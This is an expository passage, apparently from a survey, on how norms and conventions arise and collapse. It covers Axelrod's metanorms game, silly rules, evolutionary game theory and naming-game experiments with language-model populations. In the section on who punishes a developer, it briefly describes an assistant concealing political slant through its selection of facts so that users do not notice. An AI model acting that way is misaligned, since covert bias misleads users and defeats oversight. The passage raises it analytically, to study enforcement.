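The program then compares each agent's score with the average. Agents at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. If the average were −45 and the standard deviation 12, our agent's score would be just high enough to leave one copy. The program adds or removes random agents to keep the population at 20. It stores each trait as three binary digits and mutates the copies by flipping each digit with a probability of 1 percent.

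The agent would have scored −30, enough for two copies, if it had neither defected nor punished. Defecting lost it points because the others were fairly vengeful, and punishing lost it points too. Each act of punishment takes 2 points from the punisher and an average of about half a point from each of the other 19 agents, so punishers fall behind. Vengefulness therefore tends to decline, and once it is low enough, bold agents do best.

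Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each and got three quite different outcomes. He nevertheless concluded that the norm would collapse in the long term, leaving agents very bold and hardly vengeful. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, in which the norm almost always collapsed.

### Punishing those who don't punish

Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. In the metanorms game, an agent that sees a defection and doesn't punish it may be punished. Each of the other 18 agents has the same chance of noticing this leniency as of seeing the original defection. An agent that notices punishes the lenient agent with the same probability as it would a defector. The punisher again loses 2 points and its target loses 9.

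Axelrod again ran five simulations of 100 generations, and the norm took hold in all five. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favorable enough.

Galan and Izquierdo's longer runs contradict this. The norm was in place in nearly all of their 1,000 runs after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed as the runs continued toward a million generations. The starting conditions did not matter in the long run, because mutation can take the population from any state to any other. Galan and Izquierdo also changed one feature of the game at a time and ran each version 1,000 times, for up to 200,000 generations.

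| Change to the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent | It collapsed much sooner and recovered less easily |
| Costs of punishing leniency, to both sides, cut to a tenth | It collapsed quickly and did not recover |
| 10 points for defecting instead of 3 | It held in almost all runs |
| A different way of choosing which agents leave copies | It collapsed quickly under at least one alternative |

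### Why the norm holds and then fails

The norm can hold if all agents punish every defection they see. Suppose one agent has an opportunity to defect that each of the other 19 would see with probability *s*. By defecting, it gains 3 points and each of the others loses 1, which puts it 4 points ahead of them. On average, 19*s* agents punish it, so it loses 171*s* points and each of the others loses 2*s*, which reduces its lead by 169*s*. Defecting therefore leaves it ahead only if *s* is below 4/169, or about 2.4 percent. Agents bold enough to defect when *s* is much higher fall behind the others, which keeps defections rare.

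But the metanorm weakens when defections are rare. If agents defect only when they are unlikely to be seen, a failure to punish them is also unlikely to be seen. An agent that lets a defection pass saves 2 points. If each of the 18 others has a chance *s* of noticing and would then take 9 points from it, its expected loss is 162*s*. Leniency therefore leaves it better off on average whenever *s* is below about 1.2 percent.

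The simulation often has no defections. Every agent then has the same score, so vengefulness doesn't affect which agents leave copies. It can drift down by chance for many generations without any visible effect. If boldness reappears while vengefulness is low, defectors go largely unpunished and the norm collapses.

This also explains why a larger reward for defecting can protect the norm. With a reward of 10 points, the highest-scoring level of boldness rises from 2.4 to 6.5 percent. Agents then defect when they are more likely to be seen, so others have more reason to punish them. A high mutation rate also helps, because new bold agents keep appearing before vengefulness has drifted far.

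The method of selection matters because some methods let traits drift faster. The norm had almost no chance of lasting under one alternative to Axelrod's method, which picks two agents at random, copies the one with the higher score, and repeats this 20 times. This alternative seems as reasonable as Axelrod's, since higher-scoring agents still leave more copies.

The collapse in the long runs may partly depend on how Galan and Izquierdo's program handles ties. Axelrod didn't specify what happens when all agents have the same score. In that case, their program copies every agent twice and deletes half the copies at random, which adds drift just when the norm is vulnerable. If each agent left one copy instead, vengefulness would change only through mutation. Galan and Izquierdo acknowledge that handling ties differently can alter the long-term results significantly.

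Their stronger point is that Axelrod's five runs couldn't distinguish a lasting norm from one that takes a long time to collapse. A norm with a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing in each generation would survive all five runs of 100 generations about 61 percent of the time, but would almost never survive 10,000 generations. A claim that a norm is stable should therefore include a time period.

Developers might only need a norm to last for 100 product releases, but AI agents that revise their behavior every few minutes could go through 10,000 generations in a couple of months. Even developers can't rely on Axelrod's short runs alone, because modest changes to the payoffs or the selection method also made the norm fail quickly.

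Axelrod's payoffs also make metanorms look unusually powerful. In one round, an agent can gain at most 3 points by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for leniency, if all 19 others defect and everybody notices that it did not punish them. Galan and Izquierdo cite the sociologists Yamagishi and Takahashi, who observed that people may grumble at a colleague who is late to a meeting but seldom at those who don't complain about him. The version with smaller metanorm payoffs therefore seems more realistic, and in that version the norm collapsed.

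*The evolution of metanorms*, a later replication, generally supported Axelrod's results, but not his suggestion that agents must be as ready to punish leniency as to punish defection. Galan and Izquierdo think some link between the two kinds of punishment is necessary in the long run, because agents that obey the norm but leave enforcement to others would otherwise gain an advantage. Among people, metanorms vary substantially between societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, so no single setting of the model is likely to fit them all.

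### Rules that reveal whether anyone is enforcing

In Axelrod's game, the norm weakens while nobody is breaking it, and the agents cannot notice. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) suggests that apparently pointless rules can help with this kind of problem. It distinguishes important rules, which directly benefit someone when another person obeys them, from silly rules, which don't. A speed limit is important in this sense and a dress code is silly, though the dress code may mean a great deal to the people who follow it.

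Their main example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend hours a day on their arrows, which they keep warm in smoke and decorate only with dark feathers. Many of these practices don't improve the arrows' performance. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly colored feathers, and the others mock him. Onlookers learn from the mockery that the group still enforces its rules, without anyone having to suffer a theft or an assault.

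In the model, a group has 100 members. Some are punishers, who always punish violations, and the rest never do. Members meet in random pairs, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider then breaks a rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys it and loses 1 when he breaks it, so belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half its members are punishers. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Members can leave permanently at any time, and they receive nothing after that.

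Suppose 60 percent of members are punishers. A member with long experience of the group might give her estimate the weight of 50 meetings, 30 of them with punishers. If she then meets a non-punisher, her estimate falls only to 59 percent. If some event shakes her confidence, she might still estimate 60 percent but give that estimate the weight of only two meetings. Meeting one non-punisher would then lower it to 40 percent, and she may leave a group that is worth staying in.

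Silly rules reduce this danger because they let her meet more bystanders at no risk. If nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, she meets ten bystanders for every important interaction. If six of the ten are punishers, her estimate stays at 60 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add the silly interactions without removing any important ones, so members don't miss any chance to benefit from an important rule.

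In simulations of 1,000 groups for each setting, silly rules helped members stay in groups with sound enforcement and leave the others. After a shock to members' confidence, when enforcement placed little burden on them, about 75 percent of the groups in which silly rules governed nine in ten interactions survived for 250 important interactions per member. They kept about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before settling down. When the true share of punishers fell to 40 percent, so that membership did more harm than good, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

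This works only if punishers lose little by enforcing the rules. In the model, they lose points in each interaction by signaling that they will punish. When members already knew that 60 percent were punishers and each signal took 0.02 points, groups with the fewest silly rules kept their size, while those with many collapsed rapidly. Punishers in the groups that collapsed lost more by signaling than they gained from important interactions. A member is the victim in half of her important interactions and gains 0.2 points on average when she is, so she gains an average of 0.1 points per important interaction. With nine silly interactions for each important one, a punisher sends ten signals and loses 0.2 points, twice what she gains. If each signal takes 0.0005 points, she loses only 0.005.

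The model also assumes that anyone who punishes violations of a silly rule will punish violations of an important one. Suppose assistants had to state their version number before every political answer. Users could easily check this, and if they complained whenever a developer's assistant left it out, other users might infer that someone was also watching for breaches of R1. But people may enforce the formatting rule and ignore political slant because slant is harder to check, in which case the formatting rule would give users false reassurance.

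Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an AI system that learns rules by watching people should expect silly rules to vary arbitrarily from place to place, and important rules to vary less. They also conclude that when following every rule is too burdensome, the system should give up the silly ones first, which it can't do if it treats everything people enforce as equally important. They leave open whether large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules would make it harder for people to tell whether their group still enforces the others.

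### Learning to punish and learning from punishment

The members of these groups are punishers or non-punishers from the start. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied agents that have to learn to punish, and found that pointless rules can help them learn. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes an early version of this work in detail.

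Eight agents at a time move around a grid and eat berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one color are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 steps later, after which every berry the poisoned agent eats is worth 1 point. The delay makes it hard for an agent to work out which berry harmed it. Agents can also fire a beam at one another. Normally, an agent that hits another loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If a berry is taboo, an agent that eats it appears to the others in a different color, and whoever hits that agent gains 15 points instead of losing 20.

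The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when eating it was taboo. They first learned to punish offenders and then to avoid the berry themselves. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry gave them more practice at punishing, and they ate less poison. But the extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of training. Every successful punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, since the target loses 35 and the shooter gains 15, and this may have offset the later benefits. A shorter or longer experiment could have led to a different conclusion about whether the extra taboo was worth having.

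Köster and colleagues' game rewards agents for punishing offenders, so we can learn little from it about why anyone would enforce a rule when doing so leaves them worse off. In Axelrod's game, punishing offenders lowers an agent's own score, and this is the main reason his first norm collapses. Köster and colleagues also fix the taboos in advance, so their agents learn to enforce and obey rules but don't choose them.

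Punishment may also fail if the offender can't tell what it did wrong. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a small language model join two other models in a debate about exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden norm, such as replacing a common word with a made-up one. Otherwise they replied "No response." The shared reasoning made the newcomer's answers more accurate, so it had good reason to learn the norm.

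The agent largely failed when it had only a record of earlier debates, even if a much stronger model generated its messages. It did better when Wynn and colleagues added a component to work out the norm and edit its messages to fit. But it then also copied meaningless habits that the other agents didn't enforce, even when copying them carried a penalty. This is a more basic failure than the one Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned about, since the models often couldn't tell which behaviors were rules. If AI agents are to police one another, they probably need to give a reason when they refuse to cooperate.

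### Who punishes a developer

When an assistant breaks R1, the person most likely to see it is the user in that conversation. She can complain or switch to another assistant. In Axelrod's game, a punisher gives up 2 points to take 9 from the offender, but a user who switches may spend an hour moving her files while a large developer loses almost nothing. A school system that buys access for thousands of pupils has more power, so it is closer to Axelrod's punisher. A regulator can impose a much larger penalty, but none of these models includes a public body with powers that the other agents lack.

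Rival developers have the skill to detect violations and may win customers by publicizing them. They resemble the agents who earn 15 points for hitting an offender, except that nobody guarantees their reward and no change of color identifies the guilty. A law could supply both the reward and the identification if an official body ruled on violations and whoever reported one received part of the fine. Köster and colleagues compare their game to medieval Iceland, where a lawspeaker declared the rules and private individuals enforced them. But rivals may prefer to copy a profitable violation, especially if users like an assistant that agrees with them.

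A metanorm would require somebody to punish those who fail to punish the developer. For example, parents might object to a school that kept using the assistant, or voters might turn against a regulator that did nothing. These pressures exist but are probably weak compared with anger at the developer. Axelrod's original payoffs are therefore a poor guide here, and the version in which the payoff losses from punishing leniency were a tenth as large is more relevant.

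In Axelrod's game, the agent that breaks the norm also bears the penalty and, if it scores badly enough, leaves no copies. When a customer cancels an AI assistant, the financial loss falls on the developer rather than the assistant, and the developer must then decide whether to change the assistant. Withdrawing a version that drew complaints and building on one that didn't would work much like Axelrod's selection.

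A developer can also respond by making violations harder to see, whereas Axelrod's agents can't change their chance of being seen. An assistant that no longer states an opinion may still favor one side in its choice of facts, and a user who reads only one summary is unlikely to notice. An auditor could ask every assistant the same questions and compare the answers, but somebody would have to pay for the audit and act on the results.

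## Conventions in evolutionary game theory

Galan and Izquierdo needed runs of up to a million generations to find that Axelrod's norm usually collapses. In simpler games, theorists can calculate where a population will end up and roughly how long it will take. In evolutionary game theory, they do this for populations whose members reason very little and mostly copy whatever succeeds. Much of the work concerns conventions, such as driving on the left, which people follow because others do, though an alternative would have worked as well.

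### The replicator equation

The replicator dynamics describe a very large population whose members meet at random. Let *x* be the share of the population that uses a strategy, *f* the strategy's average payoff and *F* the average payoff of the whole population. The strategy's share in the next generation is

*x*′ = *xf*/*F*.

A strategy that earns 10 percent more than average therefore becomes 10 percent more common. A continuous version, d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *F*), replaces the separate generations with gradual change. Biologists use these equations for reproduction, while philosophers usually interpret them as imitation of successful people. In both versions, a strategy that nobody uses has a share of zero and stays there, so the equations cannot introduce new strategies.

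### Dividing a cake

The philosopher Brian Skyrms began using the replicator dynamics in 1996 to study how fair division might evolve. Suppose two people share a cake of ten slices, and neither has a better claim to it. Each demands a number of slices. If the demands total ten or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. In *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, Volkov (2026) gives the payoffs for demands of 3, 5 and 7. Both players face the same payoffs, so the table shows only what one of them earns.

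| Player's own demand | Other player demands 3 | Other player demands 5 | Other player demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 (modest)** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **5 (fair)** | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **7 (greedy)** | 7 | 0 | 0 |

If both players demand 5, or if one demands 3 and the other 7, neither can gain by changing only their own demand. Ordinary game theory doesn't favor any of these outcomes over the others. Yet people who play this game in experiments always split equally, according to *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999).

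Let *m* be the share of modest agents in the population and *g* the share of greedy ones. A modest agent always earns 3. A fair agent earns 5 unless she meets a greedy one, so she averages 5(1 − *g*). A greedy agent earns 7 only from modest agents and averages 7*m*. If each type starts with a third of the population, modest agents average 3, fair agents 3.33 and greedy agents 2.33. In the next generation, 35 percent of agents are modest, 38 percent fair and 27 percent greedy. As greedy agents become rarer, the average for fair agents approaches 5, and fair agents eventually make up the whole population.

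Equal division is then stable. Among agents who all demand 5, a newcomer who demands 3 earns only 3, and one who demands 7 earns nothing.

But a population with no fair agents can be stable too. Modest and greedy agents earn the same when 7*m* = 3, so modest agents make up 3/7 of the population and greedy ones 4/7. If greedy agents become more common than this, they earn less than 3 and decline. A fair newcomer would earn 5 × 3/7, or about 2.1, so fair agents could not spread. Everyone averages 3 instead of 5, mainly because a third of all meetings are between two greedy agents, who both get nothing.

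A large enough group of fair newcomers could break up this mix. If fair agents made up 17 percent of the population, with modest and greedy agents still in the ratio of 3 to 4, the fair agents would die out, but at 18 percent they would take over. A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends in that state, and a difference of one percentage point can be enough to put a population in a different basin.

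Alexander and Skyrms estimated the sizes of the basins in a version where players divide ten dimes and can demand any number from 0 to 10. They ran the replicator dynamics from 100,000 random starting points. They also placed 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each agent played its eight nearest neighbors and then copied the most successful one if that neighbor had earned more than the agent had. They ran this simulation 10,000 times, and another 10,000 times with each agent playing eight random partners in every generation.

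| Final state | Average payoff | Replicator dynamics | Eight random partners | Eight fixed neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All demand 5 | 5 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 99.7% |
| Mix of 4 and 6 | 4 | 27.5% | 25.6% | 0.3% |
| Mix of 3 and 7 | 3 | 8.8% | 5.5% | 0 |
| Mix of 2 and 8 | 2 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0 |

When agents are paired at random, equal division is more likely than not but far from certain. The unequal outcomes are mostly mild, since mixes closer to an equal split have larger basins of attraction. When agents interact with fixed neighbors, equal division is almost certain and takes over in about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 for the replicator dynamics to settle. The few runs with fixed neighbors that failed to reach equal division all began with fewer than 17 fair agents among the 10,000.

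### Why meeting your own kind helps fairness

Fairness benefits when agents often meet their own type, because fair agents do well with each other and greedy agents do badly with each other. Suppose a fraction *r* of each agent's meetings are with its own type and the rest are random. In the mix of modest and greedy agents, a fair newcomer earns 5*r* + 15/7. This exceeds the 3 that the other agents earn once *r* is above 6/35, or about 17 percent, and the unequal mix is then unstable.

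On the grid, a patch of fair agents creates these meetings automatically. A fair agent surrounded by other fair agents earns 5 from each of its eight neighbors, or 40. Suppose the patch has a straight border with a population in which some agents demand 4 and the rest demand 6. An agent just outside the patch who demands 6 earns at most 30, when five of its neighbors demand 4 and the other three are fair. The fair agents next to it then earn 35, so it copies one of them and the patch grows. Alexander and Skyrms also started some runs without any fair agents and then allowed random changes of strategy. As soon as a small clump of fair agents appeared, it spread through the whole population.

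Neither R1 nor R2 gains this advantage over the other, because followers of either rule do well with each other. If Ana meets followers of her own rule in an extra 20 percent of her meetings, her switching threshold rises from 67 to 75 percent. With an extra 50 percent, no majority would be large enough to make her switch. Clustering that spreads fair division can therefore keep two groups on different rules indefinitely.

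### Mistakes and the long run

In the replicator dynamics, the starting point determines which stable state a population reaches, and the population never leaves it. In the early 1990s, the economists Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately H. Peyton Young, studied what happens when agents sometimes make mistakes. Enough mistakes at once can move a population from one stable state to another. The population will spend more time in states that are harder to leave.

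Suppose ten agents choose between two conventions. Each agent looks at what all ten did in the last round. The better convention is worth 3 points for every agent who followed it, and the worse one 2 points. Each agent picks the convention worth more, or tosses a coin if they tie. With a probability of 0.05, it follows the other convention by mistake.

The conventions tie when four agents follow the better one and six the worse, since 4 × 3 = 6 × 2. Reaching this tie takes four simultaneous mistakes if everyone starts on the worse convention and six if everyone starts on the better one. At least four of ten agents err in the same round about once in 970 rounds, and at least six about once in 363,000.

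When there is a tie, each of the ten agents tosses a coin. The better convention then needs only five followers to win, while the worse needs seven, so the better one wins about 78 percent of the time. With this advantage included, the group stays on the worse convention for an average of about 1,200 rounds and on the better one for about 1.5 million. It therefore spends more than 99.9 percent of its time on the better convention, whichever one it started on.

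A state is stochastically stable if the share of time a population spends in it approaches 100 percent as the mistake rate approaches zero. Young showed that equal division is stochastically stable in the cake game, as Alexander and Skyrms explain.

The stochastically stable convention is the one that takes more mistakes to leave, which may not be the one with the higher payoff. Suppose the worse convention is always worth 20 points, 2 for each agent in the group, no matter how many follow it. An agent then joins the better convention only when at least seven agents are on it. Leaving the worse convention now takes seven mistakes, with an average wait of about 12 million rounds, while leaving the better one takes only four, so the group spends nearly all its time on the worse convention. In the same way, people who value a rule even when nobody else follows it, as some do in Gaus's later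 work, could make a group more likely to follow their rule in the long run.

The result also assumes that agents err equally often under either convention. In the original example, if the worse convention is strictly enforced and agents stray from it only 0.5 percent of the time, the group stays on it for about 10 million rounds at a stretch, compared with 1.5 million on the better one. Penalties for straying can therefore reverse the prediction, even if they don't change the payoffs from following either convention.

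### How long the long run is

A population of 100 agents, instead of ten, needs 40 simultaneous mistakes to leave the worse convention. At a mistake rate of 5 percent, that would happen about once in 10²⁵ rounds, which is longer than any population could wait. Alexander and Skyrms raise the same objection about the cake game. A population of 10,000 agents would leave the mix of 4 and 6 demands only if 1,334 of those who demand 6 tried demanding 5 at the same time.

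Agents move to the better convention much sooner if they respond only to their neighbors, as Ellison (1993) found in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*. Suppose the agents are in a ring and each responds to the two beside it. An agent with one neighbor on each convention would get 3 from the better convention and 2 from the worse, so it chooses the better. Now suppose everyone is on the worse convention and two adjacent agents switch by mistake. Each has the other as a neighbor on the better convention, so both stay. The agents on either side of them now also have one neighbor on the better convention, so they join. The group on the better convention grows by two each round until it covers the ring, however many agents there are.

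The worse convention can't spread in this way. If everyone on a ring follows the better convention and two adjacent agents switch to the worse one by mistake, each still has a neighbor following the better convention and switches back.

The table gives the average number of rounds before enough agents make mistakes at the same time that the population can leave the worse convention. On the ring, two adjacent agents have to err, while 40 percent of all agents have to if everyone sees everyone.

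| Who sees whom | Agents | 5% mistake rate | 1% mistake rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | 10 | 970 | 500,000 |
| Everyone sees everyone | 100 | about 10²⁵ | about 10⁵² |
| Ring | 10 | 42 | 1,010 |
| Ring | 100 | 5 | 101 |

Convergence is slower in both cases when mistakes are rare. Larger groups take far longer to change if everyone interacts with everyone, but on a ring they start changing sooner because a pair of mistakes can occur in more places. The better convention then needs at most about 49 more rounds to cover a ring of 100. Ellison concludes that history largely determines behavior in large, uniformly mixed populations, whereas evolutionary forces may decide the outcome when people interact with a few neighbors.

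A ring is especially favorable to the spread of a better convention. On a square grid where each agent has four neighbors, an agent just outside the straight border of a patch has one neighbor on the better convention and three on the worse. Switching would earn it 3 and staying earns it 6, so it doesn't switch, and the patch stops growing until further mistakes extend it. Alexander and Skyrms' patches kept growing partly because their agents copied the most successful neighbor instead of calculating their own best reply. How fast a convention spreads therefore depends on the shape of the network, the update rule and the size of the better convention's advantage, as well as on whether interaction is local.

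Large mixed populations can sometimes change quickly too. The models above treat all mistakes as equally likely, but people are more likely to make a mistake when it matters little to them. Suppose a share *x* of agents follows the better convention. The average advantage of following it is *d* = 3*x* − 2(1 − *x*), and an agent's odds of choosing it are e^(*βd*) to 1. A larger *β* means fewer mistakes. As more agents try the better convention, *d* rises, which makes others more likely to try it.

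If *β* is set so that an agent errs 7 percent of the time when everyone else follows the worse convention, the better convention's share rises from 0 to 7 percent in the first round and to 11 percent in the second. It passes 90 percent in the eighteenth round, even in an enormous population. But if agents err only 5 percent of the time at the start, the share stops rising at about 10 percent. A small difference in the error rate can therefore determine whether the population changes quickly or only after a very long wait. Gabriel Kreindler and Young later showed that fully mixed populations of any size can converge quickly if mistakes aren't too rare and the better convention's advantage is large enough.

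### When people disagree about which convention is better

In these examples, everyone earns 3 from one convention and 2 from the other, so they would all agree which is better. Members of the public, however, rank the rules in an eligible set differently from one another. For Ana, R1 is worth 2 and R2 is worth 1, while for Ben it's the other way round.

Suppose five people like Ana and five like Ben follow the same update rule as the ten agents above. If all ten are on R1, four mistakes are enough to make the Bens prefer R2, but the Anas stay on R1. This split equilibrium doesn't last, because two mistakes by the Anas bring everyone to R2, and two by the Bens bring everyone back to R1. With a mistake rate of 5 percent, the group shares a rule for about 970 rounds, splits for about 28, and is then equally likely to settle on either rule. In the long run, it spends as much time on R1 as on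 R2.

Replacing one of the Anas with a Ben gives the Bens a six-to-four majority. After a split, a single mistake by an Ana can now bring everyone to R2, while a return to R1 takes three mistakes by the Bens. Random mistakes therefore make the group about 76 times as likely to settle on R2 as on R1, and it spends nearly 99 percent of its time on R2, the rule the majority prefers. The four Anas still have reason to follow R2 when everyone else does, but this doesn't make R2 better for everyone.

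Strength of preference matters too. If the four Anas valued R1 at 4 and R2 at 1, they would be indifferent between the rules when eight of the ten people followed R2, so at least two Anas would have to switch to R2 by mistake before the others might follow. The result depends on the ratio between the values that one person gives the two rules. Multiplying all of Ana's values by ten would change nothing, because she compares them only with each other.

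In the replicator dynamics, by contrast, multiplying Ana's payoffs by ten would make her strategy look ten times as successful, and others would copy it. This makes sense when payoffs are offspring or money, which everyone measures in the same units. It's much harder to justify when payoffs measure how well a rule fits someone's moral convictions. The fact that Ana finds R1 deeply satisfying gives Ben no reason to adopt it. Models in which each agent chooses its own best reply, like Gaus's nine-player game, avoid this comparison between people and so fit public justification better. But they leave out the idea of a convention that wins because it is better for the population as a whole.

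### Which moral principles survive

In the models described so far, agents change their behavior while their preferences stay fixed. Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, ask instead which moral preferences would survive natural selection or a similar process. They start from moral foundations theory, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues trace people's moral judgments to five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

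In the model, randomly matched pairs play a game with two actions. The game's payoffs determine each player's fitness, or success in the evolutionary competition. Moral principles add a bonus to some outcomes, and each principle rewards something different. Players choose the action that gives them the highest sum of payoff and bonus.

| Principle | What earns the bonus |
|---|---|
| Care | The action that leaves the other player best off |
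| Fairness | The action that leads to the most equal payoffs |
| Loyalty | Helping a player who cooperates and harming one who doesn't |
| Authority | The action that puts the player furthest ahead of the other |
| Sanctity | The action that would be best if both players took it, whatever the other does |

These definitions greatly simplify the ideas. Avataneo and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that their version of authority leaves out deference to people in power.

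A principle is stable in a game if a small group of newcomers with any other preferences can't achieve higher fitness than the people who hold it. Avataneo and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, the five principles can produce every pattern of stable behavior in every game of this kind. Fairness and sanctity together are enough to do this, and so are care and loyalty. At least two different principles are therefore stable in almost any game, and people who hold them can coexist.

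Stability shows only that holding a principle doesn't put people at a disadvantage against newcomers, not that the principle is good for the group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a few other games, the right principle can raise everyone's fitness, but it is stable only if its bonus isn't too large. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 5 instead of 3, so the bonus for mutual cooperation must be at least 2. If it were 3, with no bonus for cooperating against a defector, players would cooperate with anyone who cooperated more than half the time. A newcomer who cooperated 60 percent of the time would average 3.8 points against them, while they earned only 3 from each other, so such newcomers would spread. With a bonus of exactly 2, players are willing to defect against such a newcomer. More generally, no principle that raises the group's fitness in the model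 remains stable if its bonus can grow without limit and override all other considerations.

These results depend on players seeing each other's moral principles before they act, which lets them cooperate with players who share their morality and protect themselves from those who don't. If preferences were completely invisible and players met at random, principles would not protect them in this way, and earlier work reviewed by Avataneo and colleagues shows that evolution would favor players who simply maximize fitness.

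Their defense is that people are fairly good at reading one another. In one experiment they cite, players who talked for as little as ten minutes predicted each other's choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma more accurately than players who hadn't talked. The results about which principles can produce stable behavior also hold when the model is extended so that players usually, but not always, see each other's preferences. But in one version of this extension, no preferences, moral or otherwise, are stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument that morality can sustain cooperation is therefore less robust than the argument that several principles can coexist.

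Avataneo and colleagues also tested two predictions with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. They expected sanctity to be stronger and care weaker in countries that rely more on markets, and the data matched both predictions. But they measured sanctity by how much people prioritized values such as free speech and democracy over low prices and order, which many religious people probably wouldn't call sanctity. A correlation between countries could also have many causes other than the games people play.

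The model is little help in choosing between R1 and R2. All five principles are stable in every coordination game it covers, so selection wouldn't eliminate any of them. The model also gives every player the same fitness payoffs, so it can't represent Ana and Ben, who disagree about which shared rule is better. Because its stability test is static, it doesn't predict how long a population would take to reach a stable morality or which one it would reach first.

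## Conventions among language models

In the simulations described so far, the researcher writes the update rule. When the agents are language models, the researcher writes a prompt instead, and the model's training determines how each agent responds to what others have done. The researcher can learn the update rule only by testing agents on many different histories. The model's training data may also include descriptions of the experiment, a problem that simpler agents don't have.

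### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play the naming game, in which two players try to choose the same name without consulting each other. A program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents who chose at random would match one time in ten and lose an average of 35 points per meeting.

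The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2, and lists what both players chose in the agent's last five meetings and what the agent earned. The agent must then say which letter Player 1 should choose next to maximize its own points. The prompt doesn't mention a group or reveal that the partner keeps changing. The program shuffles the list of letters for every agent at every meeting, so agents can't coordinate by picking the first one listed.

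Each group consisted of copies of one model. Flint Ashery and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are now several generations old.

All four models formed conventions. Three did so by the fifteenth population round, and Llama 2 took longer. A population round includes more meetings when the group is larger. Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents needed about as many rounds as groups of 24, so a larger group needs more meetings in total but not many more per agent. Agents kept trying to match whoever they met next, and this led to agreement across the whole group even though no agent was rewarded for that.

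### A favorite that no single agent shows

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, though all ten were equally useful. One reason is that a model can be more likely to choose one letter from the start. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they usually began with A, and their groups settled on A.

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested whether a group could favor one option when its individual members had no preference. They limited the choice to two letters, Q and M, asked agents with no memory to make a first choice thousands of times, and then ran 40 groups for each model.

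| Model | Agents choosing M with no memory | Groups ending on M | Groups ending on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 14 |
| Llama 2 | about 50% | 36 | 4 |

None of the first choices differs significantly from an even split, yet every Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 group ended on M. The evidence for Claude is much weaker, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time. The strength of the effect depends on the names. Llama 3 groups always chose X over Y and Alice over Bob, but they chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance.

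Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the favorite letter to the first three meetings. After one meeting, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always keeps its letter if it matched its partner's and switches to its partner's letter if it didn't. M and Q are still about equally common then. In the third meeting, the agent has two earlier meetings to consider, and it no longer treats M and Q alike. The table shows how often it chooses its last partner's letter.

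| Agent's first two meetings | If the last partner chose M | If the last partner chose Q |
|---|---|---|
| Matched twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Failed, then matched | 100% | 99.6% |
| Matched, then failed | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Failed twice | 84.8% | 45.1% |

The two columns would be the same if agents treated the letters equally. Nearly four fifths of the difference comes from agents that failed twice. These agents usually follow a partner to M but follow a partner to Q less than half the time.

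If these eight histories are equally common, agents choose M 56 percent of the time in their third meeting. Two agents who choose independently at that rate match on M 32 percent of the time and on Q 19 percent. Agents tend to keep a letter that has just matched, so more of them keep M than Q, and the gap widens until everyone uses M.

The convention a group favors therefore depends on how its individual members respond to experience, which a test of agents with no memory can't detect. When agents choose between two letters and remember five meetings, each can have 1,365 different histories, few enough to test one by one. With ten letters, there are about 10 billion. A developer may have to let its agents interact to find out which convention they will adopt.

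### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how easily a committed minority could change a group's convention. They gave every agent a memory containing only one letter, and added agents who always chose the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to switch the whole group.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
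| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

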